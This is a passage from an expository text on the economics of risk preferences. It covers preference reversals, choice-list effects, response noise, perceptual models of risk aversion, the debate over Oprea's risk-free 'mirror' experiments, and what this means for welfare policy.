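Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless answers could explain the results. Suppose a share p of answers comes from people who truly prefer the P bet, and people misreport their preference at one constant rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed shares then determine p × (1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The three experiments gave values between about 0.27 and 0.32, so this kind of carelessness can't be the whole explanation. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference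 in Gambling* later reported reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, whom subjects might suspect of deceiving them. They designed their experiments to remove as many of these causes as they could. People who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher about 70% of the time when their pay depended on their answers, compared with 56% when they received a flat fee. The opposite reversal remained rare.

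### Where the disagreement comes from

One possible explanation for the reversals is that people's preferences are circular. In 1983, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden showed that people who anticipate regret could have circular preferences of the kind that produces reversals. Another possible explanation is that people misprice one of the bets. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished between these explanations in 1990 by adding a sure amount that lay between the prices a person had given the two bets.

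For example, suppose a woman chooses the P bet but prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The experimenter has also asked her to choose between each bet and a sure $3.50. Her answers can reveal three different problems:

- If she takes the $3.50 over the $ bet, her price of $5 was too high.
- If she takes the P bet over the $3.50, her price of $3 was too low.
- If she takes the $ bet over the $3.50, and the $3.50 over the P bet, her choices form a circle.

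Only about 10% of reversals involved circular choices. About two thirds came from overpricing the $ bet alone, 6% from underpricing the P bet alone, and the rest from both errors.

A third explanation is that the pricing method causes the reversals. Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and Uzi Segal pointed out in the 1980s that people who violate the independence axiom may have good reason not to state their true certainty equivalents. A reversal would then show that they violate independence, not that their preferences are inconsistent. But reversals were common in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where nobody drew an offer or paid out a bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also found reversals about as often as before when they used prices only to rank the bets, so that a person played whichever of two bets she had priced higher.

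As described earlier, Lichtenstein and Slovic think people overprice $ bets because they start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards too little. This hardly affects a P bet, which needs little adjustment. Their second experiment, with 49 varied pairs, supports the idea that people use different information when choosing and pricing. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on which bet they priced higher. The ratio between the two prizes affected the prices but had almost no relation to the choices. One student described his ways of choosing and pricing as "two different models".

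Slovic and others went further and argued that people often have no preference until they construct one to answer a question. The evidence above fits both that view and the more modest one that people have preferences and pricing distorts them. Some of the distortion may come from selling. Giving up a chance at a large prize can feel like a loss, so a loss-averse person will demand more for it than she would pay to get it.

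### The same choice inside a list

Each row of a price list is an ordinary pairwise choice, so people don't have to state a number. The list still closely resembles the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The row where a person switches corresponds to her price, and the randomly drawn row to the offer.

Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested whether putting a choice in a list changes people's answers. Some of their 571 online participants made only one or two separate choices, and others filled in 26-row lists that included the same choices. The table shows how many took the riskier option.

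| Choice | Asked separately | Inside a list |
|---|---|---|
| $3 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4 | 23% | 45% |
| 50% chance of $3, or a 40% chance of $4 | 30% | 38% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the list takes away the appeal of certainty, which is Holt's objection to random payment applied to lists. Suppose a woman prefers a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3 in the first row of a two-row list, and would normally prefer the sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4 in the second. If the experimenter pays for one row at random, her choice in the first row already gives her a 5% chance of leaving with nothing. Taking the $3 in the second row would no longer guarantee her any money, so she may choose the gamble there too.

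A later experiment casts doubt on that explanation. In *Why choice lists increase risk taking*, Freeman and Mayraz (2019) told some participants in advance which row would count. The other rows then had no effect on the payment, but people still took more risks when the choice was part of a list. Freeman and Mayraz conjecture that people are unsure of their preferences and choose cautiously until they have thought about several related choices. If so, answers from the list might be better considered.

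Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated decisions*, found that lists distorted choices when all the rows appeared together, but not when the rows appeared on separate screens in random order. However, more people switched back and forth between the options when the rows were on separate screens. Brown and Healy conclude that this inconsistency must be part of people's preferences, since the separate screens gave people no reason to misreport. But people can still make mistakes without a reason to misreport, and a neat list makes those mistakes easier for them to notice.

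### A pattern found in prices but not in choices

The fourfold pattern of risk attitudes may also depend on whether researchers ask people to price gambles or to choose. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010), Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund had 32 students first state the most they would pay to play a gamble on gains or to avoid one on losses. Another 64 first chose between each gamble and its expected value. One decision from each task counted for real money.

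| Gamble | Expected value | Average price | Attitude in prices | Chose the gamble over its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | $2 | $4.90 | risk seeking | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | $16 | $12.20 | risk averse | 56% |
| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | −$5.70 | risk averse | 69% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | −$12.60 | risk seeking | 41% |

The average prices follow the fourfold pattern exactly, but three of the four choice results lean the other way. Ten of the 32 students who first stated prices showed the complete pattern, compared with only four of the 64 who first made choices, the number expected from coin flips. Each group then did the other task. At the end, students could look at all their prices and choices side by side and change any of them, but the disagreement between prices and choices remained.

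Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that a crude pricing rule could produce the pattern. A student might start halfway between the best and worst outcomes and move towards the likelier one. She might price a 10% chance of winning $20 at $5, which looks risk seeking, and pay $5 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20, which looks risk averse. The range of possible prices could have a similar effect. Someone pricing a gamble with an expected value of $2 has far more room to err upwards than downwards, and the reverse is true when the expected value is $16.

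This matters for prospect theory because Tversky and Kahneman's evidence for the fourfold pattern also came from valuations. Choices can still show parts of the pattern when the odds are longer. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 72% preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 Israeli pounds to a sure 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to the same chance of losing 5,000. That money was imaginary, and the probability was a hundredth of the smallest one in the 2010 experiment.

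*A hierarchical Bayesian framework for the classical patterns of risk preferences* (Joffily and van de Laar, 2026) treats the difference between choices and valuations as an established fact. In the paper's model, people's prior beliefs about probabilities and outcomes produce both the fourfold pattern in valuations and a simpler, twofold pattern in choices, without probability weighting.

### How one preference can give two percentages

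Researchers usually test procedure invariance by comparing the share of people who choose the safer option with the share whose valuations favour it. If the shares differ by more than chance would explain, they conclude that the two tasks reveal different preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow unless response noise is the same in both tasks.

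Suppose a gamble with an even chance of $30 or nothing is worth $12 to a woman. In each task, she acts as if it were worth $12 plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors follow a normal distribution and are typically about $8 when she chooses and $4 when she states a value. The table shows how often each task would make her seem to prefer a given sure amount to the gamble.

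| Sure amount | She chooses it over the gamble | She values the gamble below it |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 31% | 16% |
| $10 | 40% | 31% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% |
| $14 | 60% | 69% |
| $16 | 69% | 84% |

Her preference never changes, but she looks more risk averse in choices when the sure amount is below $12 and more risk averse in valuations when it is above $12. This happens because the noisier task always gives a share closer to one half. The shares are equal only when the sure amount is $12, and a researcher cannot know to use that amount in advance because it is what the experiment is meant to find.

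The same pattern holds for a group whose preferences are spread symmetrically around an average, as long as noise is unrelated to preferences. Stable preferences then require only that both shares fall on the same side of one half. If noise can depend on preferences, the shares can fall on opposite sides even when preferences are stable. Suppose half of a group prefer the safer option and favour it in 90% of choices and 60% of valuations. The other half prefer the gamble and favour the safer option in 40% of choices and 10% of valuations. Everyone has a stable preference, but the group as a whole favours the safer option in 65% of choices and 35% of valuations.

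O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these weaker tests to two sets of data. The first has 323 earlier experiments, nearly all of them on preference reversals. The second has 424 comparisons from the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues described earlier, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, in line with the usual view that choices make people look more risk averse. This is how many experiments reject stable preferences under each assumption:

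| Assumption about noise and preferences | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in both tasks (the usual test) | 67% | 55% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, which are also symmetric | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

The usual view may partly reflect the amounts researchers happened to offer. In about 70% of the newer observations, the terms for the safer option were worse than the average valuation. These cases match the top rows of the previous table, where noisier choices look more cautious.

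An experiment that passes these tests may still not have measured stable preferences, because the tests are very easy to pass. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. These shares are only just on opposite sides of 50%. For stable preferences to explain them, however, most students would have to prefer the $ bet and choose almost at random. That is hard to believe, because the students usually described their preferences as moderate or strong. They rated the preferences they later reversed just as strong as the others. The noise would also have to be symmetric, which it isn't if people anchor on the prize.

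Some results fail even the lenient tests. Among the students in Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment, 69% of those who stated prices first would pay more than $2 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20, but only 31% of those who made choices first chose a sure loss of $2 over the same gamble. The first share is clearly above half and the second clearly below it.

### What linked answers reveal

Researchers can run a sharper test if they know each person's choice and valuation. The test uses people whose stated valuation of the gamble is about equal to the sure amount on offer, when that amount is below the group's average valuation. Some of them probably understated the gamble's value by mistake, so on average it is worth somewhat more to them than they said. If preferences are stable, fewer than half should choose the sure amount. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' data, 55% chose the safer option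 in such cases. But the test also assumes that preferences and noise are symmetric, and the valuations in these data were visibly skewed.

For a more precise answer, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions. They divided the newer data into 84 groups, each with one valuation task and four or six choices that differed only in the amount on offer. More people choose the safer option as its terms improve, and the terms at which half of them choose it give an estimate of the average preference in choices. The researchers could then compare this estimate with the average preference in valuations.

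The averages from choices and from valuations differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groupings, depending on the estimation method. So with richer data and stronger assumptions, the assumption of stable preferences usually fails. But the differences had no overall direction, since choices indicated more risk aversion than valuations in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other.

Whether choices or valuations were more cautious depended on the options being compared. When people compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two possible payoffs, choices tended to be more cautious, by about $2 in expected value. When the gamble had three possible payoffs, valuations tended to be more cautious, by roughly $2 to $3. When both options were gambles, neither was clearly more cautious. A general rule that choices exaggerate risk aversion, or that prices hide it, would therefore be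 wrong for many pairs.

The estimates also suggest that choices are roughly twice as variable as valuations. Differences in preferences between people add to the variation in both tasks, but if each person has the same preference in both, the extra variation in choices must be noise. The figure of two depends on assuming a normal distribution. If some people occasionally pick at random, the share choosing the safer option will rise only slowly as its terms improve, and the fitted model will have very large errors in everyone's choices.

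### Is pairwise choice the benchmark?

Freeman and colleagues call a single pairwise choice the "gold standard" for revealing preferences, because economists define a preference as a ranking of pairs. A person whose only task is one paid choice has no reason to misreport, whether or not she obeys the independence axiom or considers questions in isolation. No pricing method or price list can guarantee this. A single choice is therefore the right benchmark for testing axioms about choice.

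But an honest answer can still be inaccurate. If preferences are states of mind that cause both choices and prices, then both measure them imperfectly, and choices may be the noisier measure. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that people overprice $ bets by treating choices between bets and sure amounts as correct. That seems reasonable for the student who asked for 400 points for a bet that could never pay more. In most pairs, though, neither answer is an obvious mistake, and calling the choice correct is a convention.

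Stated prices may vary little and still be wrong if everyone starts from the largest prize and adjusts too little, so precision is not a decisive reason to prefer valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and prices from the same people. A researcher with only one of them can't tell how much of a measured risk preference comes from the way she asked.

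## Do the choices express preferences or difficulty with the task?

Someone who takes a sure $45 over an even chance of $100 or nothing may dislike risk. She may also find it hard to judge what the gamble is worth, and take the $45 because its value is obvious. In that case, her choices and her stated prices could agree perfectly and still reveal little about her attitude to risk.

Difficulty with the task certainly adds noise to people's responses, which makes their preferences harder to measure. Some economists think it also biases people's judgements of gambles in predictable directions, and that this accounts for much of what researchers call risk aversion, probability weighting and loss aversion.

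### How imprecise perception can look like caution

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford published the best-known model of this kind in 2021. They started from research on perception, which shows that people who glance at a cloud of dots can estimate how many there are, but with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the number. Khaw and colleagues assumed that people have a similarly rough sense of how much a sum of money is, even though they can read the figure correctly.

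In the model, a person judges a gamble in three steps:

1. She forms an impression of each amount. Her impressions are right on average, but they vary from one occasion to the next.
2. Because an impression is unreliable, she combines it with what she knows about the amounts that are typical in such choices. The less precise her impressions are, the more she relies on the typical amount.
3. She multiplies her estimate of the prize by its probability, and picks whichever option seems to be worth more.

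Nothing in these steps involves a dislike of risk. But on average her estimate of an amount is

estimate = typical amount^(1 − b) × actual amount^b

where b is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more precise her impressions are. (This leaves out a small correction that affects all her estimates equally.) Suppose that $50 is typical and b is 0.8. For the choice between $45 and the coin toss, her estimates are

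$100: 50^0.2 × 100^0.8 ≈ $87
$45: 50^0.2 × 45^0.8 ≈ $46

Her estimate of the $100 shrinks to about $87 because $100 is well above the typical amount, while her estimate of the $45 changes little because $45 is close to it. Half of $87 is about $43.50, so the gamble seems worse than the sure amount and she usually takes the $45. Her impressions vary, though, and if they are typically off by about 25%, she takes the gamble about 42% of the time.

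The typical amount cancels out when she compares the two options. With a prize X, a winning probability p and a sure amount C, she leans towards the gamble when

p × X^b > C^b

Someone who maximises expected utility with a power function whose exponent is b follows exactly the same rule. A researcher would therefore assign this woman an r of 0.2, and would assign someone with a b of 0.5 an r of 0.5, the value for square-root utility. Neither of them minds risk, but the researcher could not tell this from their choices on any price list.

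The model also explains why caution about small bets need not lead to the absurd refusals in Rabin's theorem, because the distortion depends on the amounts on offer, not on her wealth. In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, people chose many times between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. How often they gambled depended on the ratio of the two amounts and hardly at all on their size. This counts against the theory that people maximise the utility of total wealth, but a power function applied to gains implies the same pattern. Neither the model nor the power function can explain why Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when the real stakes rose, so something else must matter once the sums are large.

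A better way to tell perception from preference is to change which amounts people usually see. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin did this in experiments published in 2022. They found that people's choices responded more to payoff differences in the range they had seen most often, which a fixed utility function does not predict.

People may judge probabilities in the same way. Suppose someone moves every stated probability a fifth of the way towards 50%, treating 10% as 18% and 90% as 82%. She then values a 10% chance of $25 at $4.50, above its expected value of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $20.50, below its expected value of $22.50. If the $25 is a loss, she will pay up to $4.50 to avoid the 10% chance but only $20.50 to avoid the 90% chance. Her valuations follow the complete fourfold pattern even though she has no taste for long shots and no special feelings about losses.

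### Being unsure of one's own answer

If these models are right, people who find gambles harder to judge should show stronger anomalies. In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested this by asking people how certain they were of the valuations they had just given. The question is about people's uncertainty over which valuation best fits their own preferences, not over whether the gamble will win. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026), Enke and Graeber use themselves as an example, saying they don't know exactly what sure amount they would find as good as a 75% chance of $80.

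In the 2023 experiments, the less certain people were, the less their valuations responded to changes in probability. Less certain people valued long shots more highly than others did, and near certainties less highly. Enke and Graeber also deliberately made some gambles harder to evaluate, which strengthened the pattern. Without this test, the link between uncertainty and anomalies could have come from differences between people, such as how hard they were trying.

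The difficulty of choosing between gambles depends on how the options compare as well as on how many payoffs they have. According to *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, two options with a given difference in value are easier to compare when they share more features and when one comes close to dominating the other. For example, an even chance of $21 or $10 is obviously better than an even chance of $20 or $10. Choosing between $15 for sure and an even chance of $31 or nothing is much harder, although the difference in expected value is 50 cents in both cases. A measure of difficulty based on these properties predicts how often people make errors, contradict themselves and say they are unsure.

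Enke and Graeber found similar results in choices13k, where people faced each problem five times in a row. They looked at 948 problems that offered a choice between a sure amount and a two-payoff gamble of similar expected value. The share of people who changed their answer at least once tended to be higher when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.53. Difficulty is a natural explanation, though not the only one, since many of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects said they had changed their answers on purpose.

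### A hundred boxes

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the classic anomalies in a task with no risk. His subjects valued each set of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and ten containing nothing, under two payment rules. Under one, the experimenter opened a single box at random and paid out its contents, so the set was a gamble. Under the other, which Oprea calls the gamble's mirror, the experimenter opened all the boxes and paid the average amount per box. In this example, the mirror pays exactly $22.50, so anyone who values it differently is making a mistake that can cost her money, whatever her attitude to risk.

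Five sets had $25 in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 of the boxes, and five had losses of $25 in the same numbers of boxes. Two more sets measured loss aversion. Half of their boxes contained a loss of $10 or $15, and Oprea measured how large a gain the other half had to contain before a subject would accept the set. He gave subjects money in advance to cover any losses.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online filled out price lists, starting with the gambles half the time and with the mirrors the other half. The software let them switch only once on each list. Each person had a one-in-five chance of being paid for a randomly drawn row.

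The average valuations of both the gambles and the mirrors followed the fourfold pattern. By Oprea's measure, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong. A subject who accepted a mirror with gains of $12 and losses of $10 would have received a sure $1, but on average subjects demanded clearly more than a $10 gain to make up for the $10 loss.

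The same people tended to show the anomalies in both tasks. A person's deviations with mirrors and with gambles, counted in the direction of the classic patterns, had a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of subjects behaved as they would if the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, showing them with gambles but not with mirrors. Another 59% showed them at least as strongly with mirrors as with gambles. Three quarters of subjects said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies in both tasks.

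When Oprea repeated the experiment with four boxes instead of 100, the arithmetic was much easier but the results hardly changed, so people weren't simply getting their sums wrong. He thinks they settled for a rough answer to avoid the effort of working out a careful one. People who answered quickly, contradicted themselves or did badly on a short reasoning test showed stronger patterns in both tasks. When he repeated the experiment with 113 students, more training and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern shrank in both tasks. It was 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

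He also replaced the price lists with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method for 100 subjects. This changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk had.

That last result is a reason to be careful about applying the findings to pairwise choices, since Oprea's main data are valuations. Harbaugh and colleagues found the fourfold pattern in prices but not in choices. If difficulty produces the pattern by pulling valuations towards the middle of a scale, it may work differently in choices, which have no scale.

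### Did people know there was no risk?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and reached a different conclusion. Simonsohn summarises their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before each task, subjects had answered four questions about a set with $16 in half of the boxes and nothing in the rest, giving the chances of receiving $16, $8, $4 and nothing. With this set, the gamble pays $16 half the time and the mirror always pays $8. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one question wrong across the two tasks.

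Among the quarter of subjects who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was about equal to their expected value, while the median valuation of the gambles followed prospect theory. Banki and colleagues concluded that many of the other subjects had taken the mirrors for gambles or had been too confused to value anything sensibly. About 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

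Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that Banki et al. both dropped everyone who made an error and, at the same time, switched from the mean to the median. Among people who made no errors, the mean valuations of the mirrors still show the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and the correlation between the two tasks stays about as strong.

Both sides can be right about the numbers, because mistakes by a minority can change the mean without changing the median. Suppose 60 out of 100 people value a mirror correctly at $2.50, and the other 40 pick a row at random on a list that runs from $0 to $25. The random answers average about $12.50, so the mean is 0.6 × $2.50 + 0.4 × $12.50 = $6.50. The median is still $2.50 because most people gave that answer.

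Oprea argues that the mistakes matter because they are lopsided. About three quarters of the deviations in the mirrors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers would be lopsided too, because the scale leaves more room for error on one side, as it did for the prices in Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment. Across the eight sets that test the fourfold pattern, random answers would go in the predicted direction about 82% of the time. The lopsidedness therefore doesn't show that people use any particular shortcut, or even that they thought about the question.

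Oprea largely accepts this. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he says what his critics call measurement error is what he designed the mirrors to detect. If careless or approximate answers produce the fourfold pattern without risk, they can also produce it with risk. He and his critics still disagree about how common such answers are in other experiments. Simonsohn thinks Oprea's unusually confusing instructions made them far more common than usual, and the rate of incoherent valuations supports him. Even people who made no comprehension errors gave incoherent valuations 12.4% of the time, more often than the subjects of any earlier experiment in his comparison.

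The claim that subjects mistook mirrors for gambles is harder to settle with these data. Oprea designed the questions to teach, so subjects had to correct each mistake before continuing. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only about 10% of subjects consistently answered as if the mirror were a gamble. He also found that subjects who made more errors deviated more from expected value with both gambles and mirrors. Mistaking a mirror for a gamble can't explain the larger deviations with gambles, but low effort can.

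Pairwise choices could help answer this, since careless answers to them drift towards 50–50 instead of resembling the pattern prospect theory predicts, but the results conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles. Wu found large differences between the two in his own experiment. With gambles, his subjects took more risks when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, as prospect theory predicts, but with mirrors the probability made no such difference. Even with gambles, only about half of them took the 10% chance.

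### An old idea about perception

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, disputes Oprea's conclusion, not his data. He agrees that people can show the classic patterns without risk, and says psychologists have known this for decades. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky based the shape of their value function partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature. They also wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". So they never claimed that probability weighting was rational or that such patterns occurred only with risk. Wakker concludes that the mirrors support prospect theory, and that complexity helps explain the patterns but doesn't replace them.

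Much of this dispute arises because people use "preference" in different senses. Oprea explains in a footnote that he means a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, whereas most economists mean a ranking that a person's choices reveal. Oprea and Wakker agree that probability weighting isn't a true risk preference in Oprea's sense. In the usual sense, a preference that arises from a perceptual error is still a preference, and prospect theory can still describe it.

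Oprea says in his replies that he doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. But he writes in his article that the theory's standard interpretation predicts that the patterns will appear only when there is risk. Wakker is right that Kahneman and Tversky never predicted this. Many economists, however, treat estimates of loss aversion as measurements of taste. This is justified only if the patterns are more than careless answers, so Oprea's results challenge their view.

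### Three ways to look for mistakes

The largest study of the question, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), reports seven experiments using pairwise choices, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It calls a choice improvable if someone who had the chooser's information and aims, and could work out the best option perfectly, would choose differently. The term covers sensible shortcuts as well as blunders, because a person who guesses to save effort may be behaving reasonably even if a more patient adviser could choose better for her.

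In the main experiment, 999 people chose between options such as $14 for sure and a 50% chance of $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's expected value as often as it was a dollar below, so people who cared only about expected value would take it half the time. In other pairs, the researchers divided both winning probabilities by five to test for the common ratio effect. The subjects showed ordinary caution and a common ratio effect, and the researchers then used three methods to test whether these patterns resulted from choices that people could improve.

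One method is to check that people understand the options. Two thirds of the subjects filled in a table of the probabilities and payoffs before each choice, and they made mistakes in 11% of the tables for gambles. A second method is to ask people how confident they are in each choice on a scale from 0 to 100. The table in this section compares the choices that each method flags as doubtful with the rest. The size of the common ratio effect is the percentage-point drop in the share of safer choices.

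| Choices | Took the sure amount | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the table | 67% | 8 |
| No mistake in the table | 75% | 15 |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 |

By both methods, the more reliable choices are more cautious and show a larger common ratio effect, so if anything, taking the gamble, rather than avoiding it, suggests difficulty with the task.

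The third method, which comes from Oprea, is to see whether the pattern also appears where it is certainly a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues replaced each gamble with a sure payment that subjects had to calculate, such as 0.5 × $30. One option was always worth more, by a dollar at most, and was therefore the right answer. But subjects who hadn't filled in tables beforehand favoured the counterpart of the safer option 64% of the time, compared with 76% for real gambles. They also showed a "common ratio effect" of 14 points, compared with 17 for real gambles. This method therefore implies that caution and the common ratio effect are mistakes, the opposite of what the confidence ratings suggest.

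### What happens when the absence of risk is plain

The three methods can't all be reliable, so Bernheim and colleagues examined each one. Checking people's understanding misses many wrong choices. In the risk-free tasks, people who had filled in the tables correctly made about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some of them may not have trusted their arithmetic.

The parallel between the two tasks depended on whether people realised there was no risk. In the risk-free tasks, 12% of the tables people filled in described a risk that didn't exist. The people who filled in those tables took the apparently safer option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. They seem to have treated the task as a real gamble and applied their ordinary caution. Their choices were wrong, but this is no reason to think the same caution is wrong when the risk is real.

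Other versions of the experiment made the absence of risk more obvious. One added a reminder in a red box. Another copied Oprea's approach by using identical pictures of 100 tickets for both tasks, and paid either one ticket drawn at random or the average of all of them. This is how each version changed the results:

| Version | Safer option, gambles | Safer option, no risk | Common ratio effect, gambles | Common ratio effect, no risk |
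|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Tables filled in before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 |
| Tickets | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Tickets and a reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |

People's caution with real gambles barely changed from one version to the next, but the similar caution they showed in risk-free tasks nearly disappeared. In the ticket experiment, people who answered every comprehension question correctly took the safer option in 81% of the gambles and 49% of the risk-free tasks.

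The task with tickets and a reminder was not easy, and subjects still picked the smaller payment 27% of the time. Their mistakes mostly cancelled out, so difficulty alone produced little apparent caution in pairwise choices.

Bernheim and colleagues also used these data to test Oprea's reply that comprehension errors reflect low effort. They argue that if careless people take the same shortcuts in both tasks, people with no errors should also be less cautious with gambles. In fact, those people were slightly more cautious. This argument is weak on its own, because carelessness pulls pairwise choices towards 50–50 and so would reduce apparent caution with gambles anyway. In Oprea's valuations, by contrast, it would strengthen the fourfold pattern. The risk-free choices are stronger evidence, because people who had made comprehension errors took the safer option 58% of the time, compared with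 the 50% expected from purely random answers.

The parallel did not come entirely from people imagining a risk. In another experiment, 375 people had to calculate the payments before choosing, and about nine in ten calculations were right. When the sure payment was the smaller one, people correctly chose the other option 93% of the time if only the sure payment required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the other option did. Some people seem to avoid an option when they are unsure of their own calculations. This is also a dislike of uncertainty, but about their arithmetic rather than a draw.

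These experiments don't rule out noisy perception as a cause of caution with gambles. In the ticket experiment, 70% of subjects said they had done calculations in the risk-free tasks, but only half said so for the gambles. Someone who calculates 0.5 × $30 doesn't need a rough impression of $30, but may still rely on one when choosing between gambles, where no calculation gives the right answer. Oprea had also warned that risk can make a problem harder to think about, so people might misjudge gambles even when they judge the mirrors correctly. The experiments tested caution and the common ratio effect, but not the fourfold pattern or loss aversion in valuations, where his evidence is strongest.

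### What does it mean to be unsure?

Bernheim and colleagues were also sceptical of confidence ratings. They asked 600 new subjects why they had been less than fully confident, and gave them a list of eight possible reasons. For half of the choices between gambles, the top reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. They gave a top rating to a reason that implied they might have chosen badly, such as having misunderstood the options, only 22% of the time, compared with 52% for risk-free choices. So a low confidence rating for a choice between gambles often seems to reflect uncertainty about the outcome rather than doubt about the choice.

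Enke and Graeber replied by repeating the exercise in their own survey of 206 people, with almost the same result. They then asked those who said they couldn't know what they would get whether they meant that the payoff was uncertain, or that this uncertainty made it hard to know which option was best for them. In 74% of cases they chose the second answer. People had to choose between two prepared explanations some time after the decision, so the figure may be too high or too low. But it shows that an uncertain payoff and an uncertain judgement are hard to separate, because the first can cause the second.

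Both sides agree that low confidence doesn't prove a mistake. Enke and Graeber say they never intended it as a general test for mistakes and would infer a mistake only when several independent methods agree. Bernheim and colleagues' three methods don't agree on caution or the common ratio effect.

### Deciding what is good for people

The dispute matters most when governments base policy on measured attitudes to risk. A policy should respect people's caution if they dislike risk, but if they are cautious because they misjudge gambles, following their choices gives them less of what they want.

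Oprea concludes that policymakers should ignore probability weighting and loss aversion when they judge what is good for people. Wakker reaches a similar view without relying on the mirrors. He regards both patterns as irrational, but thinks this makes prospect theory more useful for policy, because a researcher who has estimated the distortions can correct for them. He, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto proposed a way to do this in 2001.

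The table shows how much such a correction can matter, using the coin toss for $100. It gives the sure amount that would be as good as the toss for a person with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, depending on which parts of her behaviour count as mistakes.

| What counts as a mistake | Value of the coin toss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $37 |
| Probability weighting | $45.50 |
| Probability weighting and curvature | $50 |

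If nothing is a mistake, the sure $45 is clearly better for her. If probability weighting is a mistake, the gamble is better by 50 cents. The last row applies if curvature is also a mistake, as it would be if it came entirely from imprecise perception.

Choices alone can't show which row is right. Even a complete explanation of how someone reached her answer might not be enough, because people can endorse a habit that began as a shortcut. Buchak would also deny that giving extra weight to bad outcomes is a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise either their choices or their rules, which at least leaves the decision to those people.

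Bernheim and colleagues want strong proof before a choice is discarded as a mistake, because wrongly calling a choice mistaken can lead a government to override what people want, while missing a mistake leaves some bad evidence in the analysis. By that standard, the mirrors don't justify ignoring ordinary caution in pairwise choices, since the parallel between mirrors and gambles mostly disappears when people understand the task. They do justify distrusting a fourfold pattern that rests only on valuations, because careless answers alone can produce it.

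A policymaker has to decide which parts of her behaviour were mistakes only if the sure amount is between $37 and $50. If it were $30, the coin toss would be better for her in every row of the table, and if it were $55, the sure amount would be.

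## Do choices between gambles measure a stable personal trait?

Calling someone risk averse usually implies that she will still be cautious next year, and in tasks she has never seen. Psychologists call a lasting difference like this between people a trait. If choices between gambles measure a trait, people who look cautious in one task should look cautious when they repeat it, and should also look cautious on other measures of risk preference.

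Both tests depend on how people compare with one another. Everyone could become more careful with age, and the people who were most daring as students could still be the most daring as pensioners. Researchers therefore use correlations. A correlation of 1 means one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. A retest correlation compares the same people's scores on the same measure at two times.

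### How noise hides agreement

A person's score on any measure combines something true of her with a random error. The reliability of the measure is the share of the variance in people's scores that doesn't come from error. If the errors in measures A and B are unrelated, then

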